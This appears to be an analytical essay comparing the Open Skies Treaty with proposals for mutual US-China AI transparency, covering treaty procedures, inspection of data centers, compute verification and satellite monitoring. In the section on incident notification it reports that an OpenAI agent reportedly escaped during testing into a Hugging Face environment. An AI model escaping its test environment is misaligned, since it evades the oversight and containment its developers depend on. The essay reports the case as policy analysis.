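# How far the Open Skies analogy holds for mutual AI transparency

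## The Open Skies Treaty and what mutual AI transparency would mean

The Treaty on Open Skies allows its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and requires them to share the pictures. Members of NATO and of the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in 1992, and it has been in force since 2002. Some writers on artificial intelligence cite it as a precedent for mutual AI transparency, in which rival states, above all the United States and China, would let each other see something of how they develop AI. No such regime exists yet. How useful the treaty is as a model depends on what it did in practice, which was more intrusive but less ambitious than most arms control.

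### From Eisenhower's proposal to the treaty

In July 1955, almost four decades before the treaty, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union fly freely over each other's territory and exchange the photographs. Moscow refused, arguing that the Americans would use the flights for extensive spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. Wallner, in *Das Open Skies Regime*, considers the refusal logical and almost inevitable because he thinks the flights would have dismantled the nuclear balance of terror they were supposed to steady. Equal access favors the side that depends less on secrecy, which in 1955 was the United States.

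Thirty years later the Soviet position had softened. The Stockholm Document of 1986, as Wallner recounts, already let European states inspect one another's territory from the ground or from the air. In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea and adopted Canadian Prime Minister Brian Mulroney's suggestion to include all the members of both alliances. Negotiations opened in Ottawa in February 1990, and governments signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It entered into force almost ten years later, on 1 January 2002, because every signatory with a quota of eight or more flights, including Russia, had to ratify it first.

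### One observation flight, step by step

The treaty is interesting as a model largely because its rules are very precise. Under the full text, in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may make. The active quota cannot exceed the passive one, so a state may observe others only as often as it lets others observe it. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus, which counted as one member for this purpose. Germany, France and Britain had to accept 12 each, and Portugal two. No state could use more than half of another's passive quota.

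Members divide up the actual flights every year. The first distribution gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and those two countries four over the United States. States often flew far fewer flights than the ceiling allowed. In 2009, for example, the United States made thirteen flights, twelve over Russia and one over Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association.

A state that wants to use one of its flights must notify the host and every other member at least 72 hours before it arrives. The notice identifies the aircraft and the people coming and gives the rough length of the flight, but not the route. The host has 24 hours to acknowledge the notice and decide whether to insist on supplying the aircraft itself. But three days also give a host time to suspend a sensitive exercise, as the US Congressional Research Service (2019) pointed out.

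The observing team hands over its mission plan, with the exact route and altitude, only after it has landed at the designated airfield. The flight may begin no sooner than 24 hours later, which gives the host about a day's notice of the route and time for its inspectors to examine the aircraft and sensors. The plan may cover any point of the host's territory, including airspace the host has marked as hazardous. The aircraft must stay ten kilometers away from the border of any neighboring country outside the treaty, and it may not circle over a single spot.

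The host then has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, and its grounds are narrow:

- weather that makes the flight unsafe;
- the condition of the airfields;
- a plan that breaks the treaty's own rules.

The Open Skies Treaty does not list secrecy as a reason for changing a flight plan, and no change may put any point of the territory out of view. If the two sides cannot agree on the plan within eight hours, the observing state can cancel the flight without having it count against its quota. A host that forbids a flight must give every member a written explanation within seven days.

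Both sides fly together. When the observing state brings its own aircraft, the host may put two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus one more monitor for each sensor operator's station. When the host supplies the aircraft, the observers have the matching right. Two researchers at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, quoted in The Moscow Times (2021), called this shared cabin the treaty's unique feature.

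The treaty permits four kinds of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each, which is the smallest distance at which two neighboring objects still show up as separate. The limit is 30 centimeters for still and video cameras, 50 centimeters for infrared scanners, and three meters for sideways-looking radar. To help enforce these limits, the aircraft must fly high enough that its cameras cannot capture finer detail. At 30 centimeters, an analyst can recognize artillery, fighter aircraft and armored vehicles. Every sensor must be of a type that all members can buy, and any member may take part in certifying it. The aircraft may not carry equipment for intercepting electronic signals. Graef reported in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that states were using only the still and video cameras.

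The recordings stay on the aircraft until the flight is over, and nobody may transmit them from the air. Both sides watch as the crew seals the film or tape. The host has a right to a copy, and so does every other member that asks and pays for one. The right to buy copies matters a good deal for small countries. Most members have no suitable aircraft of their own, according to *Open Skies* by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which hosts the treaty's commission in Vienna. But they can borrow an aircraft, join another member's flight or order the pictures. The whole visit, from arrival to the end of the flight, may last up to 96 hours.

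Russia made the first flight in August 2002. Members had completed 836 flights by the end of 2011 and more than 1,500 by 2019. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. It has 32 parties today, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, and they still use it. Germany took part in twelve multinational observation and training flights in 2025, its government told its parliament, the Bundestag.

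### Openness without limits on weapons

Open Skies was a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces secrecy or improves communication between rivals without limiting what they may build. It neither removed nor capped any weapons, and the only military activity it restricted was hiding things from aircraft. The hope was that a state with no plans to attack could show its neighbors that it had none, and that officers who had flown together would find it harder to assume the worst of each other. Twenty years after the signing, the OSCE judged that the treaty had supplied significant military information and promoted a culture of cooperation between formerly rival armed forces.

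Verification, unlike transparency, means checking whether a party keeps a specific commitment, so it needs a rule to check against. Open Skies only required its members to let others observe their territory. A flight over a Russian tank park in 2005 could produce a count of the tanks, but the treaty set no limit on tanks and so gave no basis for judging whether there were too many.

The two jobs can still share equipment. The preamble mentions help in monitoring existing or future arms control agreements, and the negotiators had in mind the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, from the same years. Unlike Open Skies, that treaty set ceilings on tanks, artillery and aircraft, but its members had not managed to add aerial inspections. Open Skies flights could fill some of that gap, because the same pictures could be checked against the ceilings for evidence of compliance or cheating.

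This distinction applies to AI with little change. If Washington and Beijing agreed only to show each other their AI work, they would have a confidence-building measure, and neither could accuse the other of building too much. If they also agreed to keep training runs below a certain size, they would need verification, and a rival with a strong reason to cheat would exploit any weakness in it.

### Four levels of access to AI development

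"Transparency" can mean very different amounts of access when the thing on view is AI development. It helps to separate four levels.

The least demanding form of transparency is incident notification, in which a government tells its counterpart when an AI system has done something dangerous, particularly if the effects may cross a border. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites one such case as a reason for sustained contact between the two governments. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, reportedly escaped during testing into an environment of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain it. Such notices take little effort and could be useful within hours. But the reporting state decides what counts as an incident and how much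 to disclose, and if it reports nothing, its counterpart can't tell whether nothing happened or an incident was hidden.

Declarations would go further, with each state reporting how many advanced AI chips it has, where they are, and which training runs exceed an agreed amount of compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Europe has a similar military arrangement, the worldwide exchange of military information, under which OSCE states file regular reports on their forces. According to the German report to the Bundestag, 44 of the 57 states met their reporting duties in 2025, and Russia again did not. Counting chips across a whole country would be hard even for an honest government. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists nationwide inventories of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) among the difficulties that AI treaties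 would plausibly share with nuclear ones.

Inspection would send people, or instruments that both sides accept, into the data centers where developers train and run their models. Proposals differ widely in how much access they would allow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests trial inspections as a late stage in developing an international AI agency. These inspections would cover only the largest clusters of chips and would have to protect trade secrets. A unique identifier on each chip would make them much easier. According to the paper, this could take a long time. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for the proposed agency, got a standard inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

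*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is far more demanding, and would move the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities. Its notes describe large data centers as the easy part because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. That is plausible, but knowing where a data center is doesn't establish what an inspector would learn inside it.

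Open access to research needs no inspectors. Developers publish their methods or their models' weights (the numbers a trained model consists of), and with the weights, anyone who has suitable chips can run and test the model. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) presents this as a rare advantage when the two countries trust each other so little, because researchers anywhere can check an open-weight model against a standard without relying on the developer's word. But published weights reveal little about models still in training or those that a company or an army keeps to itself. A proposal for "total research transparency" would require much more openness.

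Inspection of data centers is the level of transparency that most resembles Open Skies. In both, the observing state sends people into the host's territory with instruments that the two sides have agreed on, and the host's officials can accompany them but cannot choose the evidence. With incident notices and declarations, the observed state writes the account itself. Open research resembles the treaty less than its name may suggest, because it isn't reciprocal. An Open Skies member gained the right to fly over others by accepting flights over its own territory, whereas a company that publishes its weights gives them to everyone, including rivals that publish nothing.

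AI inspections would differ from Open Skies flights in what they cover and how close they get. Open Skies covered a country's whole territory, so an aircraft could pass over a site that the host had never mentioned. Inspections of the largest known clusters would miss a data center that nobody had found or declared. But AI inspectors would get much closer to what they inspect. An aircraft photographs the outside of a hangar from several kilometers up, while someone with access to a data center and its code may be within reach of what the host most wants to protect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says that, for AI agreements in general, compliance checks may require on-site inspection and access to code, which states will have to weigh against privacy and national security. In 1992 negotiators could settle much of the same conflict by limiting image resolution to 30 centimeters,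 but nobody has an equivalent number for AI.

### Who draws the comparison

Most people who mention Open Skies in connection with AI give it only a sentence or two. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop on how states and companies might reduce the risks of AI, cites the treaty as an example of agreed observation because it lets members collect data on some military capabilities. The example is meant to show that rivals have accepted this kind of observation before, and it does.

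The passage is less precise about the purpose of the observation. It lists Open Skies with the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as an agreement with verification as a key feature, although Open Skies had no arms limits of its own to verify. It also describes the Biological Weapons Convention as having a mechanism for third-party verification, whereas *Governing dual-use technologies* attributes cases of non-compliance to the convention's lack of a formal verification protocol. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military AI, had drawn on the Cold War record for a narrower purpose, to find confidence-building measures that would make military AI less likely to set off a conflict by accident or misreading.

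Longer studies tend to choose other precedents. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* draws on nuclear arms control, and the plan for an international AI agency is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These precedents suit the questions the studies address. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement, and assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. The Open Skies Treaty offers little help with that problem because it set no weapons limits to evade.

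The Open Skies analogy is more useful for a smaller goal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, expects each country to make the most important decisions domestically, out of national self-interest. It still sees two uses for engagement between the countries, which are making both countries' systems safer and letting each side know more about which safety practices the other does or does not follow. Like Open Skies, the second use would not require either government to stop building anything.

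## What an observer can see: military forces and AI models

The main objection to the Open Skies analogy is that observation from outside can't reassure a rival about AI. This is mostly right as long as the observer stays outside the building, but both premises behind it are partly wrong. The first is that the treaty worked because its members feared an army massing for attack, and armies are large, slow and visible. The second is that AI capability lies in model weights, code and know-how, which nobody can see from the air.

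### What the aircraft missed

Armies are easier to see than software. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 military technologies and rated armored vehicles and combat aircraft as easy to tell from their civilian counterparts. An armored division also takes time to assemble.

But a photograph of tanks near a border can't show whether their commander has orders to exercise or to invade. Activity inside buildings was also hard to observe. Vaynman and Volpe quote a US official who wrote in 1967 that states could often locate nuclear plants by their own means, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites a historian on a similar problem with conventional forces. Aerial photographs between the world wars could support an estimate of an enemy's air strength, but revealed little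 about its reserves or how many aircraft it could build once war began.

Open Skies flights could give members the narrow reassurance that no large force was gathering in the open. AI observation should have to meet the same standard. It would be useful if it could rule out one or two dangerous developments, even if it didn't reveal a rival's plans.

### Two terabytes, and the machines that produce them

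The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored as a two-byte number, take up two terabytes. They fit on a drive smaller than a paperback, and a ten-gigabit connection can send them across the world in about 27 minutes. Unlike an armored division, they can also be copied, which makes counting pointless because an inspector who finds one set learns nothing about how many others exist.

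However, the weights can't be used without chips. Holding this model in memory would alone take 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, the capacity of Nvidia's H100. That is a small installation, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running a model takes relatively few chips. Running it for millions of users, or as a large number of agents working at once, takes far more.

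Training a frontier model is even harder to hide because it requires thousands of chips and the power and cooling to run them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that even BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that was small by current standards, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts. Analysts can estimate the capacity of large sites from satellite images, within limits.

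Observers can't see a model's weights, but they can see the facilities that produce them. Nuclear arms inspectors have long monitored enrichment plants for a similar reason, because finished warheads are so easy to hide. Timing is the difficulty for AI, since a tank can be counted for decades, while the physical evidence of a training run ends with the run. The weights can be moved anywhere afterwards.

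### Two identical data centers

Suppose a company builds two data centers from the same plans, with the same chips, cooling equipment and power supply. It uses one to answer customers' questions and the other to train a new model. The two look the same from the air, and sharper cameras wouldn't help, because they differ in what the chips are computing. The company could also swap the two jobs overnight without changing either building.

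Electricity data is of limited help to an observer. Ansari concludes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and found no published study of how often monitoring power use would raise false alarms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also predicts that classifying chip activity from power use will be difficult when a state is trying to deceive the observer.

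Measurements taken inside a data center work better. Ansari describes classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as network traffic and chip activity. The operators were cooperating, though, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate disguise. Even without cheating, 95 percent accuracy may be too low for a treaty. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5 percent of 200 lawful data centers would leave diplomats with ten false accusations to resolve.

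### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe name the two things that make this hard. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian one. It depends on the equipment's physical properties, how developers produce it, where and how its owners deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one use will see many others.

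They sorted the technologies on both measures and compared the result with the history of arms control:

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with few technical obstacles | Warships, aircraft, armored vehicles: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

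They use the term "dead zone" for cases where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. Checking compliance then requires inspection so close that it exposes too much else. Anti-satellite weapons are their main example. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. During the Cold War, the United States was unwilling to let Soviet inspectors get close enough to tell the difference, and three rounds of talks failed.

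Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect the obstacles to controlling it to be insurmountable. Their warning is serious, but AI wasn't one of their 24 cases, and they were thinking mainly of telling military AI systems from civilian ones. Under an agreement on large training runs, inspectors would need to establish how much computation a run used, which they could do without knowing whether the model was for military or civilian use. They would still have to enter buildings full of other secrets, so the integration problem remains.

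Distinguishability can also change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers. The United States stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement that followed, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles and space rockets having become easier to tell apart.

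If they are right, AI negotiators might do better to change the data centers than to improve the cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one way to do this. Inspectors would group chips into clusters of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each cluster and very slow ones to the outside. A cluster could still answer text queries but could not efficiently join a large training run. The two otherwise identical data centers would then differ in their wiring, which an inspector can check without reading any code.

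### The transparency-security trade-off

Access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. Coe and Vaynman built a formal model of this transparency-security trade-off, in which one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. Under a deal, the first state has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what the cheater expects to lose. S is the value of the deal, which the cheater loses if its rival finds out. The rival finds out either because the arming succeeds, with probability λ in each period, or because monitoring catches the attempt first, with probability τ. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain. G is the advantage of being newly armed over being caught and punished, k is the cost of trying to arm, and δ discounts the future.

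A deal needs more monitoring when the prize for cheating, G, is bigger. With no discounting and invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for S and 1 for k, monitoring must catch at least a third of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded if G is 50, and at least two thirds if G is 80.

A state can also give too much access. Past some level, the monitoring state knows so much about its rival's weaknesses that it would do better to exploit them than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum access that reassures one side is below the maximum that is safe for the other. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

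Their evidence includes Iraq, which obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after it had given up its weapons programs. Saddam Hussein feared that inspections of his palaces and security service would help the United States overthrow him. This fear had some basis, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A government that turned AI inspectors away to protect its military secrets could also expect others to suspect it of hiding something prohibited.

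The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was more successful. Satellites could monitor fixed silos, but these missiles moved on launchers, so verifying the treaty required inspectors. Both superpowers objected to letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. American negotiators then proposed a sensor at a missile factory's exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

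Coe and Vaynman count overflights as one form of cooperative monitoring, so their theory covers Open Skies as an easy case. The treaty set no weapons limits to verify, so its members could accept images too coarse to reveal much. An AI agreement that capped training runs would need far more access, at sites that may hold model weights, customer data and military work.

### When better monitoring means better spying

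Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues in his August essay *Proving the Negative* it is only half true that better technology lets states check more while intruding less. He considers an agreement that would require the United States and China each to declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. To check a run's size, monitors might need chip inventories, network traffic and records of how busy the chips were. They could also use this data to work out how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its security agencies.

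AI can make a monitoring agreement harder to reach because it helps inspectors infer secrets from information that seems harmless. A series of compliance reports, combined with satellite images and hiring data, may reveal a laboratory's development schedule. The inspected state must also consider what its rival could extract from stored records years later with better tools. It therefore restricts access, which makes its rival less certain about compliance. The rival then asks for more access, and the inspected state's fear of spying grows.

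Daley's remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The factory sensor of 1987 did much of this for missiles. Open Skies also had a version of it, because its resolution limits capped what anyone could learn and the host could get a copy of every image. Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether filterability can work for AI data centers against a determined state. So far, researchers have measured and reduced leakage only in six small verification tasks.

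He also cautions that a large training run is a warning sign that a more capable model may be coming, but doesn't measure capability. Better algorithms can produce the same ability from a smaller, permitted run, and a model that reasons for longer before it answers can gain abilities with no new training, so any compute threshold would need regular revision. Tank counts had a similar weakness, since they left out training and morale, but a new research paper couldn't double the power of an existing tank force.

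The warning also has to come early. Daley notes that if monitors discover a forbidden run after the developers have finished and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

### What could replace the aircraft

Inspection is the most mature substitute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to check that declared chips are not moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection of data centers as relatively established but relatively invasive, and short-notice demands that users send back randomly chosen chips as novel. These checks establish where the chips are, but a treaty on training would need to establish more than that.

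Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more confident about what inspectors could achieve at declared sites. They would combine resident inspectors with cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work, and would cut the power if doubts remained. They expect this to keep working even if dangerous models come to need much less compute, and expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first. But their study covers only technical feasibility, not sovereignty or commercial secrecy, which are the reasons a government would refuse resident inspectors.

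Records from the chips could reduce the need for people on site. An H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers those counts weak evidence when the owner is hostile, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging. He says a tamper-resistant meter still needs research and development. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so a program that began today would finish between 2032 and 2034.

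Cryptographic proof would come closest to filterability. As data passes in and out of a cluster, a device computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and records the time. The hash reveals nothing useful about the data but changes if anyone alters a single character. Inspectors later pick a period at random, and the operator must produce the original data and show that it matches the recorded hashes. A computer that both sides trust can then repeat part of the declared work and compare results. To hide a lie, the operator would need a false history that matched the hashes already recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the recording step. Providing the trusted computer is a separate problem, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes shared infrastructure of that kind as difficult to achieve.

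Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he reviewed, and says the tools treaties need most are generally the least ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a compatible but more hopeful view in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort, even if algorithms improve quickly and developers can spread training across many small sites. They think observation without the other side's cooperation is of limited use here, mainly showing the broad shape of a rival's investment.

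*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that no single method has to be perfect. Some are on the chips, some are on equipment around them, and some rely on personnel, including whistleblowers. Incomplete coverage is harder to fix than an imperfect method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* finds that, because a trained model can run on so few chips, checks on how chips are used would give high confidence only if they reached virtually every relevant cluster.

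### How much research to open

A more radical answer is to stop protecting most of the secrets. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. It compares four transparency options and gives a rough estimate, for three of them, of how much algorithmic progress would leak:

- **Total research transparency** (about 67 percent) makes nearly all algorithms, code and experiments public at once. Weights and some training data stay inside the data centers.
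- **Filtered transparency** (about 47 percent) puts researchers and computers inside a guarded boundary. American and Chinese auditors work there too. Three things may leave: redacted reports, model weights on their way to the data centers that run models for users, and the researchers themselves when they go home.
- **Algorithmic security** (about 14 percent) keeps researchers and auditors on site and stops them from communicating with the outside.
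- **A shutdown** of large-scale AI research has no estimate, because there would be no new algorithms to leak. Declarations and physical inspections would be enough to enforce it.

The project calls these very rough guesses and says its members are not security experts, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The reasoning behind them is stronger. Researchers can memorize an algorithm and leave with it, so real secrecy would require confining them, and the objection was right at least about know-how.

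Total research transparency relies on model weights being too big to memorize. It would cap outgoing data at about one megabyte per second, so sending out a two-terabyte model would take 23 days and use the entire connection. Everything sent would also appear in a public record.

The AI Futures Project prefers total openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Outside scientists could check safety claims, and companies would have less reason to race for algorithms that their competitors would see at once. An employee of the AI evaluation organization METR also supports the idea in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, citing METR's experience. When METR assessed risks at several AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and for months only a small group of its staff could see all the answers. The employee argues that total openness would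 make it almost trivial to check whether a company follows a rule.

The same post concedes that companies would lose most of the value of their intellectual property and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. In 1955 Washington could offer open skies knowing that Moscow depended more on secrecy, but in AI research Washington would have more to lose. Daley expects a leader to refuse even limited monitoring if it believes its advantage will last.

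## Whether public monitoring makes a treaty redundant

If anyone can buy a satellite photograph of a rival's data centers, a government may wonder why it should negotiate for the right to see them. American critics of Open Skies raised a similar question about tanks. *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019) summarizes their argument that the United States had equal or better pictures from its own intelligence satellites, and that the other members could rely on what Washington shared or buy commercial images. The critics were largely right that commercial satellites had come to match the treaty's image quality, but most of the treaty's value came from something other than the images.

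### The pictures caught up

In October 2001, three months before the treaty entered into force, only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could take pictures with one-meter resolution, according to KeepTrack's *Planet Labs Blackout*. The treaty allowed its aircraft 30 centimeters, so its early members got sharper images than any company could sell them from orbit. By 2018, 38 countries had reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites, and 666 such systems were in orbit, according to a US Air Force count cited by Wilson (2021). In January 2026 the American company Vantor photographed the venue of its sales meeting from orbit at 30 centimeters and put the picture online 13 minutes later, according to Werner's *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* (2026). The two 30-centimeter figures are not quite equivalent, because satellite companies usually quote the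 width of a pixel, and two objects must be more than one pixel apart to show up separately, but both resolutions are good enough for counting armored vehicles.

Aircraft kept some advantages over satellites. *Making a Better Treaty on Open Skies* (Jones, 2021) pointed out that they can fly below cloud and linger over an area. Bell and Wier added that a host has three or four days' warning of a satellite pass but only about 24 hours' notice of an aircraft's route. The advantages in cloud and warning time have since shrunk. Radar satellites can image through cloud, and *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes five that belong to the Emirati company Space42, the last three of which entered full operation in June 2026. All five resolve 25 centimeters, while the treaty limited radar on its aircraft to three meters. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has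 more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the world's land once a day, which leaves less time to hide an armored division between passes.

### Who can switch the pictures off

But customers have no right to commercial images, and governments have repeatedly cut off access. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The American company Maxar, now Vantor, then disabled Ukraine's access to images it had been getting through a US government program, DW (2025) reported. Access came back within about a week, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*, but that is a long time to go without those images while tracking an invading army.

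The restrictions of 2026 went much further. On 28 February the United States and Israel began striking Iran. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days on 6 March, extended the delay to 14 days and the area to all of Iran on 11 March, and stopped general release indefinitely on 4 April. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to do so. Vantor also limited access, but said it was following its own policies. By November Planet had only partly restored access, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). In July the European Union also agreed, at Washington's request, to delay images of the Gulf from its public Copernicus satellites by 24 hours, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite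 images’ release* (2026).

The US government has restricted commercial satellite images without using its legal powers to do so. American operators need a license that lets the government order them to withhold images, a power known as shutter control, but the government has never formally invoked it. In 2001 it bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's pictures of Afghanistan, at an initial price of more than $1.9 million. In 2026 it asked companies to withhold images, and it is their largest customer.

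The blackout only partly worked. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places. Reporters at the Washington Post located 128 satellite images that Iranian media had published and checked 109 of them against lower-resolution European images. They found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. But one of the reporters told the Columbia Journalism Review that Planet's recent images would have let them be more precise and fully confident that the published pictures were genuine.

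An Open Skies aircraft would not have helped in Iran in March 2026, because nobody would have flown one there during the war. The treaty compares more favorably with commercial imagery in a crisis short of war, because a member that forbids a flight must explain itself to all the other members, while a company that stops selling an image doesn't owe its customers a similar explanation.

### What satellites did not supply

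The treaty also gave its members evidence that both sides had reason to accept. A host that had watched the crew seal the recordings could not easily call a picture fake. Bell and Wier thought this especially useful to the United States, because its false claims about Iraq had left many people unwilling to trust its intelligence.

Their most recent example was a flight over Ukraine in December 2018, after Russia had attacked Ukrainian vessels in the Sea of Azov. The United States and Ukraine used the treaty to collect what Bell and Wier call shareable and incontrovertible imagery, in a year for which the members had failed to agree on any regular flights. American satellites could presumably have photographed the same ground, but Washington could show the aircraft's pictures to any government without exposing what its spy satellites can do. The flight was also a public show of support, made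 with Ukraine's agreement. The flight is weaker evidence that rivals accept each other's pictures, because the host was Ukraine rather than Russia.

Commercial satellites have since taken over some of this work. In 2022 Robert Moultrie, the US defense undersecretary for intelligence, said that shareable commercial images had made it easier to quickly declassify analysis of Russia's intentions toward Ukraine, according to Nextgov's *As satellite images reshape conflict, security worries mount* (2022). Even small states can afford such images, since the European company Airbus charges a few hundred dollars for a high-resolution one.

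Access to commercial imagery still depends on the seller. Bell and Wier predicted in 2019 that smaller allies would hate to become Washington's clients for imagery, and Kelevitch describes how Saudi Arabia discovered in 2026 that someone else could cut off the imagery it relied on. The Open Skies Treaty gave small states access in their own right.

Satellites can't replace the contact between officers who inspect an aircraft together, sort out air traffic problems and then share a cabin for hours. Jones calls this regular cooperation between military establishments unprecedented. A state also can't show goodwill by letting a satellite pass overhead, because it has no choice. A government that accepts an observation flight chooses to let its rival look, and if it stops accepting flights, its neighbors learn something from the refusal.

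### Why the United States left anyway

Bell, Wier and Jones all argued for keeping the treaty between 2019 and 2021. So did presidential candidate Joe Biden, who said in May 2020 that the United States and its allies benefited from being able to observe Russian forces at short notice. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made the official case for leaving. His statement, as Jones quotes it, cited Russian violations and accused Moscow of using the flights to target American infrastructure.

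That charge is hard to reconcile with the claim that the pictures were redundant. If commercial satellites made them worthless to the United States, they were worth little to Russia too. In 2016, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency had raised the worry that Russia might gain an unfair advantage by processing its digital treaty images. Bell and Wier answered that Russia could process commercial images in the same way. After the US withdrawal, Russia wanted assurances that the remaining members would not pass their treaty pictures on to the United States, so it seems to have thought the pictures still had some value to the Americans.

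Jones attributes the American exit mainly to the Trump administration's general rejection of multilateral agreements. Redundancy probably didn't cause the exit, but it meant the United States lost little by leaving. The country kept its own satellites and no longer needed to replace its two observation aircraft from the 1960s, a project for which Congress had appropriated nearly $150 million. The allies, which had asked Washington to stay, lost more.

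### Finding data centers in public records

A government could likewise decide against an AI agreement if it believed it could already learn enough from open-source monitoring, meaning inference from public material. The best public test of that belief is the work of Epoch AI, a research organization that maps large AI data centers.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find AI data centers. They get leads from company announcements, news reports and social media, then search satellite images for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Local permits add details. For example, diesel generators pollute, so a company usually needs an air-quality permit for them, and the permit gives their number and capacity.

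The analysts then estimate the power from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the analysts multiply the estimated capacity of each cooling unit by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Epoch's model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit.

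Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misreading the equipment causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building that size. Epoch's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Even a perfect power estimate may not show who uses the site, since companies often keep their rental deals secret.

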